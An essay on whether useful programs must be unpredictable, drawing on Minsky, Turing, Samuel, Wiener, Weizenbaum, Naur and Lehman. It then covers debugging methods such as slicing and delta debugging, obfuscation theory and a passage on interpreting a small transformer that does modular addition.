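Appel and Haken used more than a month of computer time because they could not tell in advance whether all 1,834 arrangements were reducible. Similarly, Minsky wrote that programmers can rarely foresee all the details of how their procedures will interact, and "that, after all, is why we need computers".

His remark suggests an argument about useful programs in general:

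1. People run a program to learn something they don't know.
2. If they could predict its output, they would have no reason to run it.
3. Every useful program therefore has an output that people can't predict.

Minsky made a narrower claim, about large programs and only the details of what happens inside them. But if the broader argument worked, anyone who wanted a useful program would have to accept an unpredictable one.

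### Lifts and payslips

The first premise doesn't fit a lift's control program. A passenger who presses 5 knows where the lift will stop, but she still needs the program to run, because predicting that she will reach the fifth floor won't take her there. Programs that control brakes, traffic lights and washing machines are useful in the same way, and people would stop using them if they were unpredictable.

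Nobody knows on Monday which floors the lift will visit on Tuesday, because nobody knows which buttons people will press. If the engineer who wrote the program knew the buttons, she could say where the lift would stop. She can already say that it will never move with its doors open, whatever anyone presses.

A payroll program does give its users information, since the clerk who runs it doesn't know the week's figures beforehand. Suppose a worker earns £15 an hour for the first 40 hours and £22.50 an hour after that. For 43 hours, the program works out 40 × £15 + 3 × £22.50 = £667.50. With enough time, the clerk could do this sum by hand for each of 10,000 workers, but the firm still has a good reason to run the program, because a computer is faster and makes fewer mistakes. The second premise is therefore false too.

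The clerk's sum takes the same steps as the program, so it isn't a prediction. But the clerk can use the pay rule to predict other things with hardly any work. Two people with the same hours and rate will get the same pay, and since a week has only 168 hours, nobody at this rate can earn more than £3,480, so a payslip for £66,750 must be wrong. According to Rosenberg, people who can't check a complex system in this way have to do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. A payroll program that left its users in that position would be less useful.

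Many useful programs resemble the payroll program. In a 1979 paper that Rosenberg quotes, Weizenbaum said that most computer systems "deal with sheer magnitude" and not with complexity at all. Rosenberg's example is the huge stores of records that businesses keep. She also quotes Minsky, who worried that there were "too many ways a dumb system with a huge data base can be useful".

### Programs that outplay their authors

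The argument works better for programs that solve problems. One of Minsky's examples was STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that tackled school algebra problems in English. In one of them, Mary is 24. When she was the age that Ann is now, Ann was half of Mary's present age. How old is Ann? Most people can't answer at once, so they would learn something from the program's answer, 18. Even someone who couldn't have predicted that answer can easily check it. Six years ago Mary was 18, as Ann is now, and Ann was 12, which is half of 24.

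Minsky also mentioned a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. To choose a move, the program looked ahead at the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for several moves. It scored each position it reached by adding up features such as the number of pieces on each side, each multiplied by a weight. It then picked the move that would leave it best off if the opponent also played well. The program adjusted the weights as it gained experience, partly by playing against another version of itself.

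If each side always has seven possible moves, looking three moves ahead means scoring 343 positions, and looking five moves ahead means scoring 16,807. Samuel could not score that many during a game, and the weights had changed since he started, so he could not foresee the program's moves. But he had good reason to expect it to play well. A player who looks further ahead and judges positions sensibly will usually beat one who doesn't, and in 1959 he reported that a program could learn to play better than its author after eight or ten hours of practice. He could not expect it to beat everyone. Minsky credited it with playing "at the master level", but in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two of the world's best players.

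Samuel's program suggests a sound version of the argument about usefulness, with a weaker conclusion. If Samuel could have predicted the program's move in every position during a game, he could have played those moves himself and been at least as good a player. A program that beats its author must therefore sometimes make moves that the author can't foresee in the time available. Similarly, neither the payroll clerk nor anyone else can state 10,000 figures in the few seconds the program takes.

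When people run a program to get an answer, then, they usually don't have that answer and have no easier way to get it. But they need to know something else, such as a rule the answer has to obey, a way to check it, or how often the program has been right before. This fits Minsky's remark about a range of acceptable answers. All of this can be true of a small program whose author understands its steps.

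### What surprise shows

More than a century before Minsky's essay, Ada Lovelace stated the view he was attacking. In notes published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) replied to her in the paper that proposed his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

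Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think a machine could think for itself, and that this didn't show it was impossible. He then considered another version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He explained that he often rushed his predictions, for example by assuming that the voltage in one place was the same as in another. By the time he ran the experiment, he had forgotten the assumption, so the result surprised him.

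If this is why machines surprise people, surprise is poor evidence that machines originate anything. Turing would have been surprised less often by the same machines if he had been more careful. He expected critics to say that his surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That is a fair answer to someone who applies the objection only to machines, but a railway timetable can also surprise a traveller, and nobody thinks the timetable is creative.

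Turing had a better point about why people expect machines to be unsurprising. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The Collatz rule is a counterexample, because anyone can order a computer to apply it to 27, but few people who know the rule would guess that 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1. Lovelace's remark and Turing's surprises are compatible, because people can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. Samuel had written a program that could beat him, but he still sided with Lovelace in a 1960 dispute with the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

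Turing also anticipated programs like Samuel's. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He expected that its teacher would often know very little about what went on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Samuel was in a similar position once his program had changed its weights.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. When someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried. At two seconds each, trying every number would take about 630 million years. His challenge was to people who saw only the numbers, and someone with the program's instructions could have worked out any result with enough time and paper.

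Some programs are useful because outsiders can't predict them. An encryption program would be worthless if an eavesdropper could work out what it had done. But its users must still be able to predict that decrypting a message will give back the original. So even the kind of program that best fits the claim about usefulness has to be predictable to its users in some respect.

Weizenbaum demonstrated how much surprise depends on what the observer knows. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that in 1962 he published an article about a program that played the simple game five in a row and seemed intelligent. He described its strategy fully enough for readers to write the program themselves. He later wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what people typed. It ranked "everybody" above "I", so someone who complained about everybody could get the reply "Who in particular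 are you thinking of". Many users thought the program understood far more than it did.

Weizenbaum knew how ELIZA produced its replies, but he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it and treated it as a person they could confide in. He could have traced every reply without foreseeing this, because it depended on the users. An author can therefore predict a program's output without being able to predict what will happen when people use it.

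### Who is responsible for the output?

Useful programs don't have to be unpredictable to their authors, but perhaps many become so in practice. Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on incomprehensible programs and, as Rosenberg notes, quotes Minsky's account of patched programs. Weizenbaum shared some of Minsky's doubts that a computer does only what people tell it to do. The magazine *Computers and People* (1976), which reprinted part of the book, quoted him as calling this truism "problematical" because there are many ways to "tell" a computer something.

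In a 1972 passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum objected that incomprehensible programs left no human responsible for "what the machine says". Because patchwork programs gave people no theory to dispute, people also had no basis for challenging a decision.

This matters less for games. The University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum, *What computers shouldn't do*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. But if the computer keeps winning, people can tell that it chooses good moves even when they can't explain them. They can similarly check STUDENT's answers by putting the ages back into the problem.

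No outcome in court shows that a decision was right, as checkmate shows that a chess program has won. A defendant has to know the reasons for a sentence to judge whether it is fair, and if nobody can give any, there is nothing to appeal against. Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, and perhaps even correct ones, but he thought they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". People may find this too sweeping, since a program could apply a published rule that they do accept. But his example suggests that unpredictable output is hardest to justify when people can't judge it without knowing how the program reached it.

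Weizenbaum wrote in 1979 that even huge systems could be comprehensible if they were models of "very robust theories". In a passage from his 1976 book, which his granddaughter Natalie reproduced on her blog, he wrote that one programs "not because one understands, but in order to come to understand". He compared this to writing. A writer puts down the word "because", finds that she can't finish the sentence, and realizes that she hadn't understood her subject. A programmer can discover the same thing when her program goes wrong. Unforeseen results expose mistakes in her ideas, and if she learns from them, later versions should surprise her less.

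### A theory in the programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur tried to explain why some programs become harder to understand over time. He thought the main product of programming was the programmers' own knowledge, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and its documentation were secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the job it does in the world and why it is written as it is. They can also see how best to change the program when it has to do something new.

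Naur supported this with two stories. One group of programmers had written a successful compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. Yet several of the major changes they proposed ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. Instead, they wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

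His other story was about a program of around 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and found its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites where it ran had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into problems that the installers could easily resolve.

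These are anecdotes about unnamed groups, and the people who did better also had much more practice with the programs. Naur complained that nobody seemed to have tested programming methods properly in controlled experiments, and his own view had no such support either. But the installers are still a useful example. They understood a program more than twenty times the length of the seL4 kernel well enough to find its faults, while the same program baffled other professionals, so its length can't explain the difference between the two groups.

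Naur made the stronger claim that nobody could ever write the theory down. To modify a program well, a programmer has to recognise that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He argued that rules can't capture such resemblances, just as they can't capture the similarity between two faces or two tunes. This part of his argument is weaker now that computers can recognise faces and tunes after training on examples, though people can't easily read what the computers have learned. Even if nobody can write such knowledge down as rules, it doesn't follow that only people can have it.

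Sweigart (2025), a software developer, also doubts in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* that the theory is impossible to write down. He thinks documentation is usually poor because organisations neglect it once a program works. He adds that people can reconstruct how a program works from its code, although the process is slow and messy. The seL4 proof supports him up to a point, because its programmers wrote down more than 150 invariants that explain why the code is safe, and a machine can detect when a change breaks one. But a newcomer can't learn from a list of invariants what users want from the kernel or which future changes its designers had in mind.

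Naur said a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. This is perhaps the clearest way a program can be useful although nobody understands it. But a dead program can still be predictable in everyday use. Staff who have used a dead payroll program for years will know what to expect from it, at least while the pay rules stay the same.

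### Programs that have to keep changing

Pay rules change often, and so do many other things that programs deal with. In 1980 Meir Lehman, a software engineer who had studied the growth of IBM's operating system OS/360, distinguished programs like a payroll or airline booking system, which he called E-type, from programs like a square-root routine. A specification can permanently settle what a square-root routine has to do, but a booking system is part of the activity it serves. When an airline installs one, its staff and passengers change how they work and travel, and they soon want the system to do other things. Lehman argued that E-type programs become less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting them, and more complex unless someone works to prevent it.

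Programmers can't predict what an E-type program will have to do in ten years, because they don't know what laws, customers and competitors will require. This is ignorance about the world, like not knowing which lift buttons people will press, and they may still be able to predict very well what the current version will do. Lehman's claim that complexity tends to grow is more relevant, though he drew it from a small number of large systems. A complex program is also not always unpredictable.

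Together with Naur's account, it suggests how usefulness could lead to unpredictability in practice. People keep changing a program because they find it useful. Meanwhile, as Rosenberg observed, programmers come and go, until the people maintaining the system are not those who made the first design decisions. Each change by someone without the theory can make the program harder for the next person to understand. If this explanation is right, usefulness puts programs at risk of becoming unpredictable, but a stable team, good documentation or regular simplification can reduce the risk.

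### AI-written code

Naur assumed that programmers build up a theory as they write. If an AI system writes the code, perhaps nobody ever had one. Natalie, a programmer herself, argued that people need to program to understand the logic of what they are making. She later found the same idea in her grandfather's book. She thinks code from language models is at most a stopgap where good programming tools are missing.

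Jarred Sumner reported in July 2026 that the port of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days under one engineer, or about 48,700 lines a day. A person reading one line every two seconds for eight hours a day would get through 14,400, so a single engineer could have read less than a third of the code, even doing nothing else.

An engineer who hasn't read the code of a ported program may still have a good idea of what it does. Porting a program means rewriting it, for instance in another programming language, so that it behaves as before. The old version serves as a specification, and people can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This won't reveal every difference, since nobody can try every input. But if the new version also keeps the old structure, anyone with a theory of the old program will already understand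 much of the new one. Someone who asks an AI system for an entirely new program has neither of these advantages.

Sweigart says that people who can't program and get a language model to write software for them have no theory of the program, and can only ask the model to fix any bugs they notice. He is less sure whether the models have one. He replaced all the names in a 170-line memory game with meaningless ones and gave the code to GPT-4o and GPT-5, and both identified the game. But he points out that the original code had long been online, so the models might have recognised it from their training. He also argues that models make too many mistakes to have a theory, but this argument is weak, because programmers who have one make mistakes too.

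In 2025 Sweigart thought language models could not comprehend large systems, because a model could take in only a couple of hundred thousand tokens at a time. But people don't read half a million lines at once either, and the port of Bun a year later shows that AI systems can at least do extensive work on a program of that size. If models become good at explaining unfamiliar code, they could make reviving a dead program much easier than Naur expected.

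Naur's description of a theory also suggests a test of whether the person in charge of AI-written code has one. We can ask that person to explain how the program's parts relate to its job, justify how they are written and say how a new requirement would affect them. An engineer who planned the structure and left a model to fill in the details might do well. A manager who typed a short request for a payroll program probably would not, though the manager could still reject a payslip that broke the £3,480 limit. If the firm started paying double for Sundays, the manager would have to rely on the model to find every part of the program the new rule affected.

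## Can an unexpected result be explained after the run?

In his dispute with Samuel, Norbert Wiener accepted that people may eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can make (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). But he saw no reason to expect the understanding to take less time than the machine's run, or even to arrive within a given number of years or generations, so it might come too late to be useful. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

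Wiener was thinking especially of machines that learn, such as Samuel's checkers program. He thought their designers no longer understood many of the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions, and so might not know when to intervene. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly, but he can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his body. Similarly, having an off switch within reach doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

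Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people put in, apart from rare malfunctions. He said that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This doesn't answer Wiener's point about time, though it may be right. Samuel couldn't work out the checkers program's moves during a game, even though every move followed from its rules and experience.

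Samuel hadn't changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), his comments on an older essay by Wiener, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and in another draft he complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was judging how much harm computers had done by 1981. How quickly anyone can explain what a machine has done is a separate question, and it depends on the methods available.

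### What changes once the program has run

Someone who wants to rule out a failure before a run has to consider every possible input, but someone explaining a failure afterwards has only one input and one run to examine. Testers could easily miss the memory error in Lean's runtime, but someone whose program has crashed because of it can look up the size the program requested. The run also settles questions that no general method can answer in advance, such as whether the program stops on this input and which instructions it reaches.

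A programmer can also test a suspected cause by changing it and running the program again. In *Why does my program fail?*, Zeller (2002) contrasts this with ordinary diagnosis, in which measurements and experiments are expensive. A doctor can't repeat a patient's illness without the fever to see what changes, but a programmer can rerun a program as often as necessary and look at any variable along the way.

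Such a test can show that something made a difference without showing why, as when changing a letter in a message changes its SHA-256 hash. So the methods below explain some results much better than others.

### Working backwards from a wrong payslip

Suppose the payroll firm now pays double for overtime on Sundays. A worker on £15 an hour does 43 hours, with the three extra hours on a Monday, and gets £690 instead of £667.50. The relevant part of the program has seven statements:

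1. Read the worker's address.
2. Read the hours, the hourly rate and the day of the overtime.
3. Set the overtime multiplier to 1.5.
4. If the day is 1, change the multiplier to 2.
5. Set the pay to 40 × rate + (hours − 40) × rate × multiplier.
6. Print the address.
7. Print the pay.

Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, keeps only the statements that could have affected a chosen value. To find the slice for the pay, we start at statement 7 and work backwards. The pay comes from statement 5, which uses the hours, the rate and the multiplier. Statements 3 and 4 can both set the multiplier, and statement 2 reads the hours and the rate. The slice leaves out the two statements about the address.

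This is a static slice, which covers every possible run, while a dynamic slice covers only the run that happened. In this run statement 4 replaced the 1.5 with 2, so statement 3 had no effect on the result and is left out too. The reader can now see that the program treated the overtime as Sunday work because the day was 1. The clerk's form counts Monday as day 1, but the programmer counted from Sunday.

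In a real payroll program, the slice might remove thousands of irrelevant statements and the calculations for the other 9,999 workers. But it can't always remove much. In the square-root program, the printed V depends on every other variable, so the slice is the whole program. In SHA-256, almost every step affects every bit of the output. A slice can also include statements that happened to make no difference, which the programmer can check by changing them, and it can't include a statement that is missing from the program.

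Weiser also proved that no method can find the smallest static slice for every program. If a statement comes after code that may never stop, we can't tell whether the statement matters without knowing whether that code stops. A dynamic slice avoids this problem because the run is already over.

### Repeating the same run

A programmer can't test causes by rerunning a program that behaves differently every time. Many programs behave this way because they depend on the clock, on messages from other computers, or on the order in which their concurrent parts take turns. With record and replay, a recorder saves everything that reaches the program from outside during a run, along with the timing. The programmer can then feed the record back in to reproduce the run.

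The recorder doesn't need to save every state, because replaying the program computes them again. The record is therefore much smaller than a full trace, but the programmer can still recover any part of the trace from it. rr, a tool developed at Mozilla, records and replays ordinary Linux programs in this way. It runs a program's parts one at a time so that it can reproduce their order exactly, which slows down programs that rely on many processors. Replay also can't reproduce a fault that didn't enter through the recorded channels. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the balloon telescope's memory, the replay would probably give the correct reading, and the difference would suggest a hardware fault.

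Amy Ko and Brad Myers built the Whyline, a tool that records a run and lets the programmer click on something on the screen and ask why it looks that way. The tool traces the causes backwards, much as dynamic slicing does. The programmer can also ask why something did *not* happen. The Whyline then looks for code that could have produced the missing result, and then for the condition that kept that code from running.

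Ko and Myers reported in 2009 that programmers who used the Whyline on real bug reports succeeded about three times as often as a control group and worked about twice as fast. This was a small laboratory study by the tool's inventors, but unlike Naur's anecdotes it had a control group. It suggests that professionals often fail to explain results they could have explained, because they look in the wrong place.

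### Delta debugging

The next method, delta debugging, doesn't require anyone to look inside the program. Suppose a program crashes on an eight-line file only if lines 3 and 7 are both present, and nobody knows this yet. Delta debugging finds the two lines by running the program on smaller and smaller parts of the file.

The search first tries each half of the file. If neither half causes a crash, it cuts the file into smaller pieces and tries each piece alone, then the file with each piece removed in turn. Whenever a smaller file crashes the program, the search continues with that file. It skips any combination it has already tried.

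| Tests | Lines kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1234, 5678 | no crash |
| 3–6 | 12, 34, 56, 78 | no crash |
| 7 | 345678 | crash |
| 8 | 3478 | crash |
| 9–12 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | no crash |
| 13 | 478 | no crash |
| 14 | 378 | crash |
| 15 | 38 | no crash |
| 16 | 37 | crash |

After test 16, the only way to make the file smaller is to remove line 3 or line 7, and tests 9 and 11 showed that neither line causes a crash alone. Trying every combination would have taken 254 tests. But for a file this short, delta debugging is slower than removing one line at a time and putting it back if the crash goes away, which would have taken only eight tests.

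The method has an advantage on long inputs because it can discard half the material at once. Zeller and Hildebrandt proved in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) that if a single item causes the failure regardless of what else the input contains, the method needs at most 2 log₂ n tests for an input of n items, or about 40 for a million characters. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n tests, or about a trillion for the same input.

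Most of their experiments needed far fewer tests than the worst case. They fed random characters to six Unix programs in 96 runs, 42 of which crashed. One of the crashes was in a program for drawing graphs, and 24 tests reduced its input from a million characters to one. They also reduced a 755-character C program that crashed GCC, a widely used compiler. Two tests cut it to 188 characters, and another 731 tests, which took 34 seconds, cut it to 77.

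A user reported that the web browser Mozilla crashed while printing a certain page. Zeller and Hildebrandt recorded 95 user actions, such as key presses and mouse movements, that reproduced the crash. By replaying parts of the recording, they found that three actions were enough: opening the print window with the keyboard, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. They used the same method to reduce the page from 896 lines to one. Together, the two reductions took 139 runs and 35 minutes on a slow PC. A further search by characters showed that the browser crashed when printing a page with only the tag SELECT, which creates a list of choices.

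### What a small failing input explains

This is easier to understand than 896 lines. But the original page had several SELECT tags, and the method returned only one. If each could cause the crash on its own, removing that one from the original page would not have prevented it. So the tag explains the crash in the sense that it was enough to cause it, but the crash might have happened without it.

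The result is also minimal only in a limited sense, because removing any one item stops the failure but removing two together might not. For example, if a program rejects files with unmatched brackets, deleting just one bracket of a pair prevents the crash, so a pair that is irrelevant to the crash can remain in the result.

Another random test crashed flex, a program that generates code for recognising patterns in text. The method cut the input from a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then used more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. Flex was crashing because the input was too long for the space set aside for it, so hardly any individual character mattered. The method only produces a string of 2,121 characters. A person still has to notice that its length causes the crash, an explanation that covers other inputs too.

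Zeller and Hildebrandt found another complication when they checked whether the small inputs caused the same crash as the original ones. A thousand random characters had crashed nroff, a document formatter, and the method had reduced them to two. The researchers then counted a crash only if the program was in the middle of the same functions as in the original crash. Now 60 characters were necessary, so the two-character input had exposed a different fault. They pointed out that a stricter comparison always makes the result larger, and that reproducing everything about a run takes practically the whole input. As in Hempel's ink stain example, people have to choose which feature of an outcome to explain.

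The method can also require a very large number of runs, as Zeller acknowledged. *Generalizing and Criticizing Delta Debugging* notes that it relies on a crash that happens every time and on input that a computer can replay. These limits don't seem to have reduced its influence much, since almost every later tool for shrinking inputs builds on it, according to the online text *Delta Debugging*.

A small input doesn't locate the fault in the program. Zeller and Hildebrandt found that the GCC crash happened only when the compiler tried to make the code faster, and that either of two settings prevented it, but they still couldn't say which part of GCC was wrong. AskIgor, a later tool described in *An introduction to Delta Debugging*, therefore applied the same search to the program's state. The user supplied one run that worked and one that failed, and the tool worked out which differences between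 their variables mattered at successive moments. It listed these as a chain of causes leading to the failure.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Changing part of a system and running it again can also mislead. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which treated a computer chip as though it were a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed it, traced its wiring and built a simulation of its 3,510 switching transistors. Jonas and Kording ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on this simulation. They could record every transistor at every moment without error, which no neuroscientist can do with brain cells. They also knew the right answer, because engineers understand how the chip works.

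Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time to see whether each game would still appear. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the rest stopped some games but not others, and in a few cases stopped only *Donkey Kong*. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the job of those few transistors was to run *Donkey Kong*.

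Each of those experiments was sound, since *Donkey Kong* wouldn't run without the transistor. But it would be a mistake to infer that the transistor's function has something to do with *Donkey Kong*. The transistor may be part of a circuit for adding numbers, which the other two games didn't use in a way that exposed the damage. The payroll statement that doubled the worker's overtime pay was easier to interpret because the programmer already knew what a multiplier was for.

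The other analyses went wrong in different ways. Some neurons respond strongly to particular sights, so Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest point on the screen. They found some, but these transistors have no direct role in producing brightness. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in regions of the chip, as an electrode does in the brain, and saw rhythms like those that some neuroscientists take as a sign of a special state of organisation. The rhythms had no such significance in the chip. A statistical summary of all the transistors did pick out real signals, including the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, but only someone who already knew about the clock would have recognised it.

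Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found real patterns without revealing how the chip processes information. They acknowledged that the differences between a brain and a microprocessor were a reason for caution, since a brain has far more parts working at once, tolerates damage better, and evolved instead of being designed. But they saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain, which is harder to understand in most respects.

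A better reply is that the experiments were poorly chosen. A video game uses almost everything in a processor, so it is a bad way to find out what one part does. An engineer would instead run tiny programs, such as one that adds 1 and 1 and then 1 and 2, and compare the results. There are also some grounds for optimism, since people have explained many of the chip's circuits using the work of the enthusiasts who photographed it. But they knew in advance that a processor has registers, adders and a clock, so they knew what to look for. The study therefore shows that complete records and unlimited experiments aren't enough without suitable ideas about what the parts might be doing, which is a warning for research on neural networks too. It doesn't show that nobody could understand the chip.

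### Programs made to be unreadable

So far, explanations have failed because people lacked time, the right experiment or the right ideas. Cryptographers have studied whether a programmer can deliberately prevent explanation. Program obfuscation rewrites a program to make its text as hard to understand as possible without changing its outputs. A company might want this to hide a trade secret in software it sells.

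Ideally, the text of an obfuscated program would reveal only what a person could learn by running it. Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs whose text reveals more than running them does, whatever method is used to obscure it.

A simplified version has two secret numbers, a and b, each chosen at random and 128 bits long. It works in two modes:

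- In the first mode, it takes a number and returns b if the number is a. Otherwise it returns 0.
- In the second mode, it takes the text of a program, runs that program on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Otherwise it returns 0.

Suppose an altered version of the program has a first mode that always returns 0. Someone who can only run the two versions will practically never tell them apart, because they would have to guess one of the secrets, and each has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Someone with the text can tell at once by setting a copy of the program to its first mode and giving the copy's text to the program itself in its second mode. The first version returns 1 and the altered one returns 0. Scrambling the text doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled copy still has to give the right result when it runs.

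This proof concerns specially built programs and reveals only one fact about them, so it doesn't show that anyone with a program's text can explain it. The person who carries out the trick needn't understand the code and still doesn't know a or b. The theorem also doesn't rule out obfuscators that work on other programs or meet a weaker standard.

Barak and colleagues proposed such a standard, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, then after one of them is obfuscated, nobody should be able to tell which one it was in a feasible amount of time noticeably better than by guessing.

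This kind of obfuscation hides as much as any other can. Suppose another method turned a program P into Q, whose text was harder to understand, and we pad P to the same length as Q. Nobody can tell an obfuscated P from an obfuscated Q. The obfuscated Q can't reveal more than Q itself, because anyone who has Q could obfuscate it themselves. So the obfuscated P is at least as hard to understand as Q. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum used this reasoning in 2007 to call such obfuscation the best possible.

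For years nobody knew how to do it. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013, but it relied on new and poorly understood mathematics, and other researchers broke several schemes of that type. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction that is secure if four kinds of problem are as hard as cryptographers believe. Two involve solving equations with random errors added, a third involves a type of algebra on elliptic curves, and the fourth involves predicting the output of very simple random-number generators. Cryptographers had studied all four before, but nobody has proved that any is hard, and a large quantum computer would solve the elliptic-curve problem. The construction is also much too slow for ordinary software.

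### Is a program's text enough to explain it?

Two programs can both return the 64-bit number nearest to the square root of their input but use different methods. One improves a guess by Heron's method, and the other repeatedly halves the range containing the root. Their outputs are always identical, so if we make the programs the same length and obfuscate them, nobody can feasibly discover which method the programmer wrote, even with the full text. A complete trace or further runs wouldn't help, since anyone with the text can already produce them.

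If the assumptions hold, a person with a program's text can't always work out the idea behind it. The same limit applies to other programs, including AI systems, that have only a feasible amount of computing time. With unlimited time, a reader could try every possible original program of the right length, along with every random choice the obfuscator might have made. Wiener's suggestion that people can comprehend any machine "sooner or later" might then be true, but it could take longer than the age of the universe.

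The programmer who kept the original can still explain the method in a sentence, so the obfuscated text has an explanation, but its readers have no way to find it. There is also no evidence that ordinary programs are like this. Obfuscation uses carefully placed secrets and random choices, whereas a program that people have patched for twenty years is untidy by accident and usually still contains fragments of its programmers' ideas. The theorems show that unreadable programs can probably exist, but not how common they are.

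Some explanations require only a program's inputs and outputs, which obfuscation preserves. A slice of an obfuscated program would probably include nearly all of it, but delta debugging would work as before. Zeller and Hildebrandt didn't have to read GCC or Mozilla to shrink the inputs that crashed them. A user who couldn't understand the obfuscated text could still discover that lines 3 and 7 of a file make the program crash.

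## Can the computation inside a trained neural network be explained?

A programmer who obfuscates a square-root program still knows which method it uses. Nobody initially knows which method a trained neural network uses, because nobody chose the method.

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes on the total after a small adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The neurons usually form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. People write the short code that does this arithmetic, but what the network does depends on its weights, which come from training.

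Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and should output 6 when its input is 2. It outputs 2w, so if w starts at 1, the output is 4 too low. The training procedure calculates how steeply the squared error, (6 − 2w)², falls as w rises, and changes w in proportion. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984, and so on towards 3. The programmer doesn't need to know that the answer is 3. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, using a vast amount of text.

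A model with 70 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 140 billion operations. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 4,400 years to trace a single token. A computer can record the result of every operation, but the results don't have names such as "hours", as the variables in the payroll program did. Someone who knows that a certain neuron had the value 0.37 still doesn't know what it was for. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with their microprocessor, although they could check their conclusions against what engineers already knew.

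### A network that adds on a clock face

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to find the parts and steps inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the field's most complete successes, in very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained them to add whole numbers that wrap round at 113, just as hours wrap round at 12 (on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2).

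The networks had learned to treat each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock face each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. If a network has the cosine and sine of each angle, two standard formulas give the cosine and sine of the angles added together:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The cosines of 240° and 180° are −0.5 and −1, and the sines are −0.87 and 0, so the formulas give 0.5 and 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The right answer scores 1, and the others score less.

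With 113 numbers on the clock, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The networks avoided this problem by using several clocks whose hands move by different amounts. Suppose a second clock moves its hand 40 places for every 1 added. An answer that is wrong by 1 is then 127° away and scores −0.61. An answer that is wrong by 17 scores 0.99 on the second clock but only 0.59 on the first. When we add the two scores, the right answer gets 2, the answer that is wrong by 1 gets 0.39, and the answer that is wrong by 17 gets 1.58. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such clocks, or frequencies.

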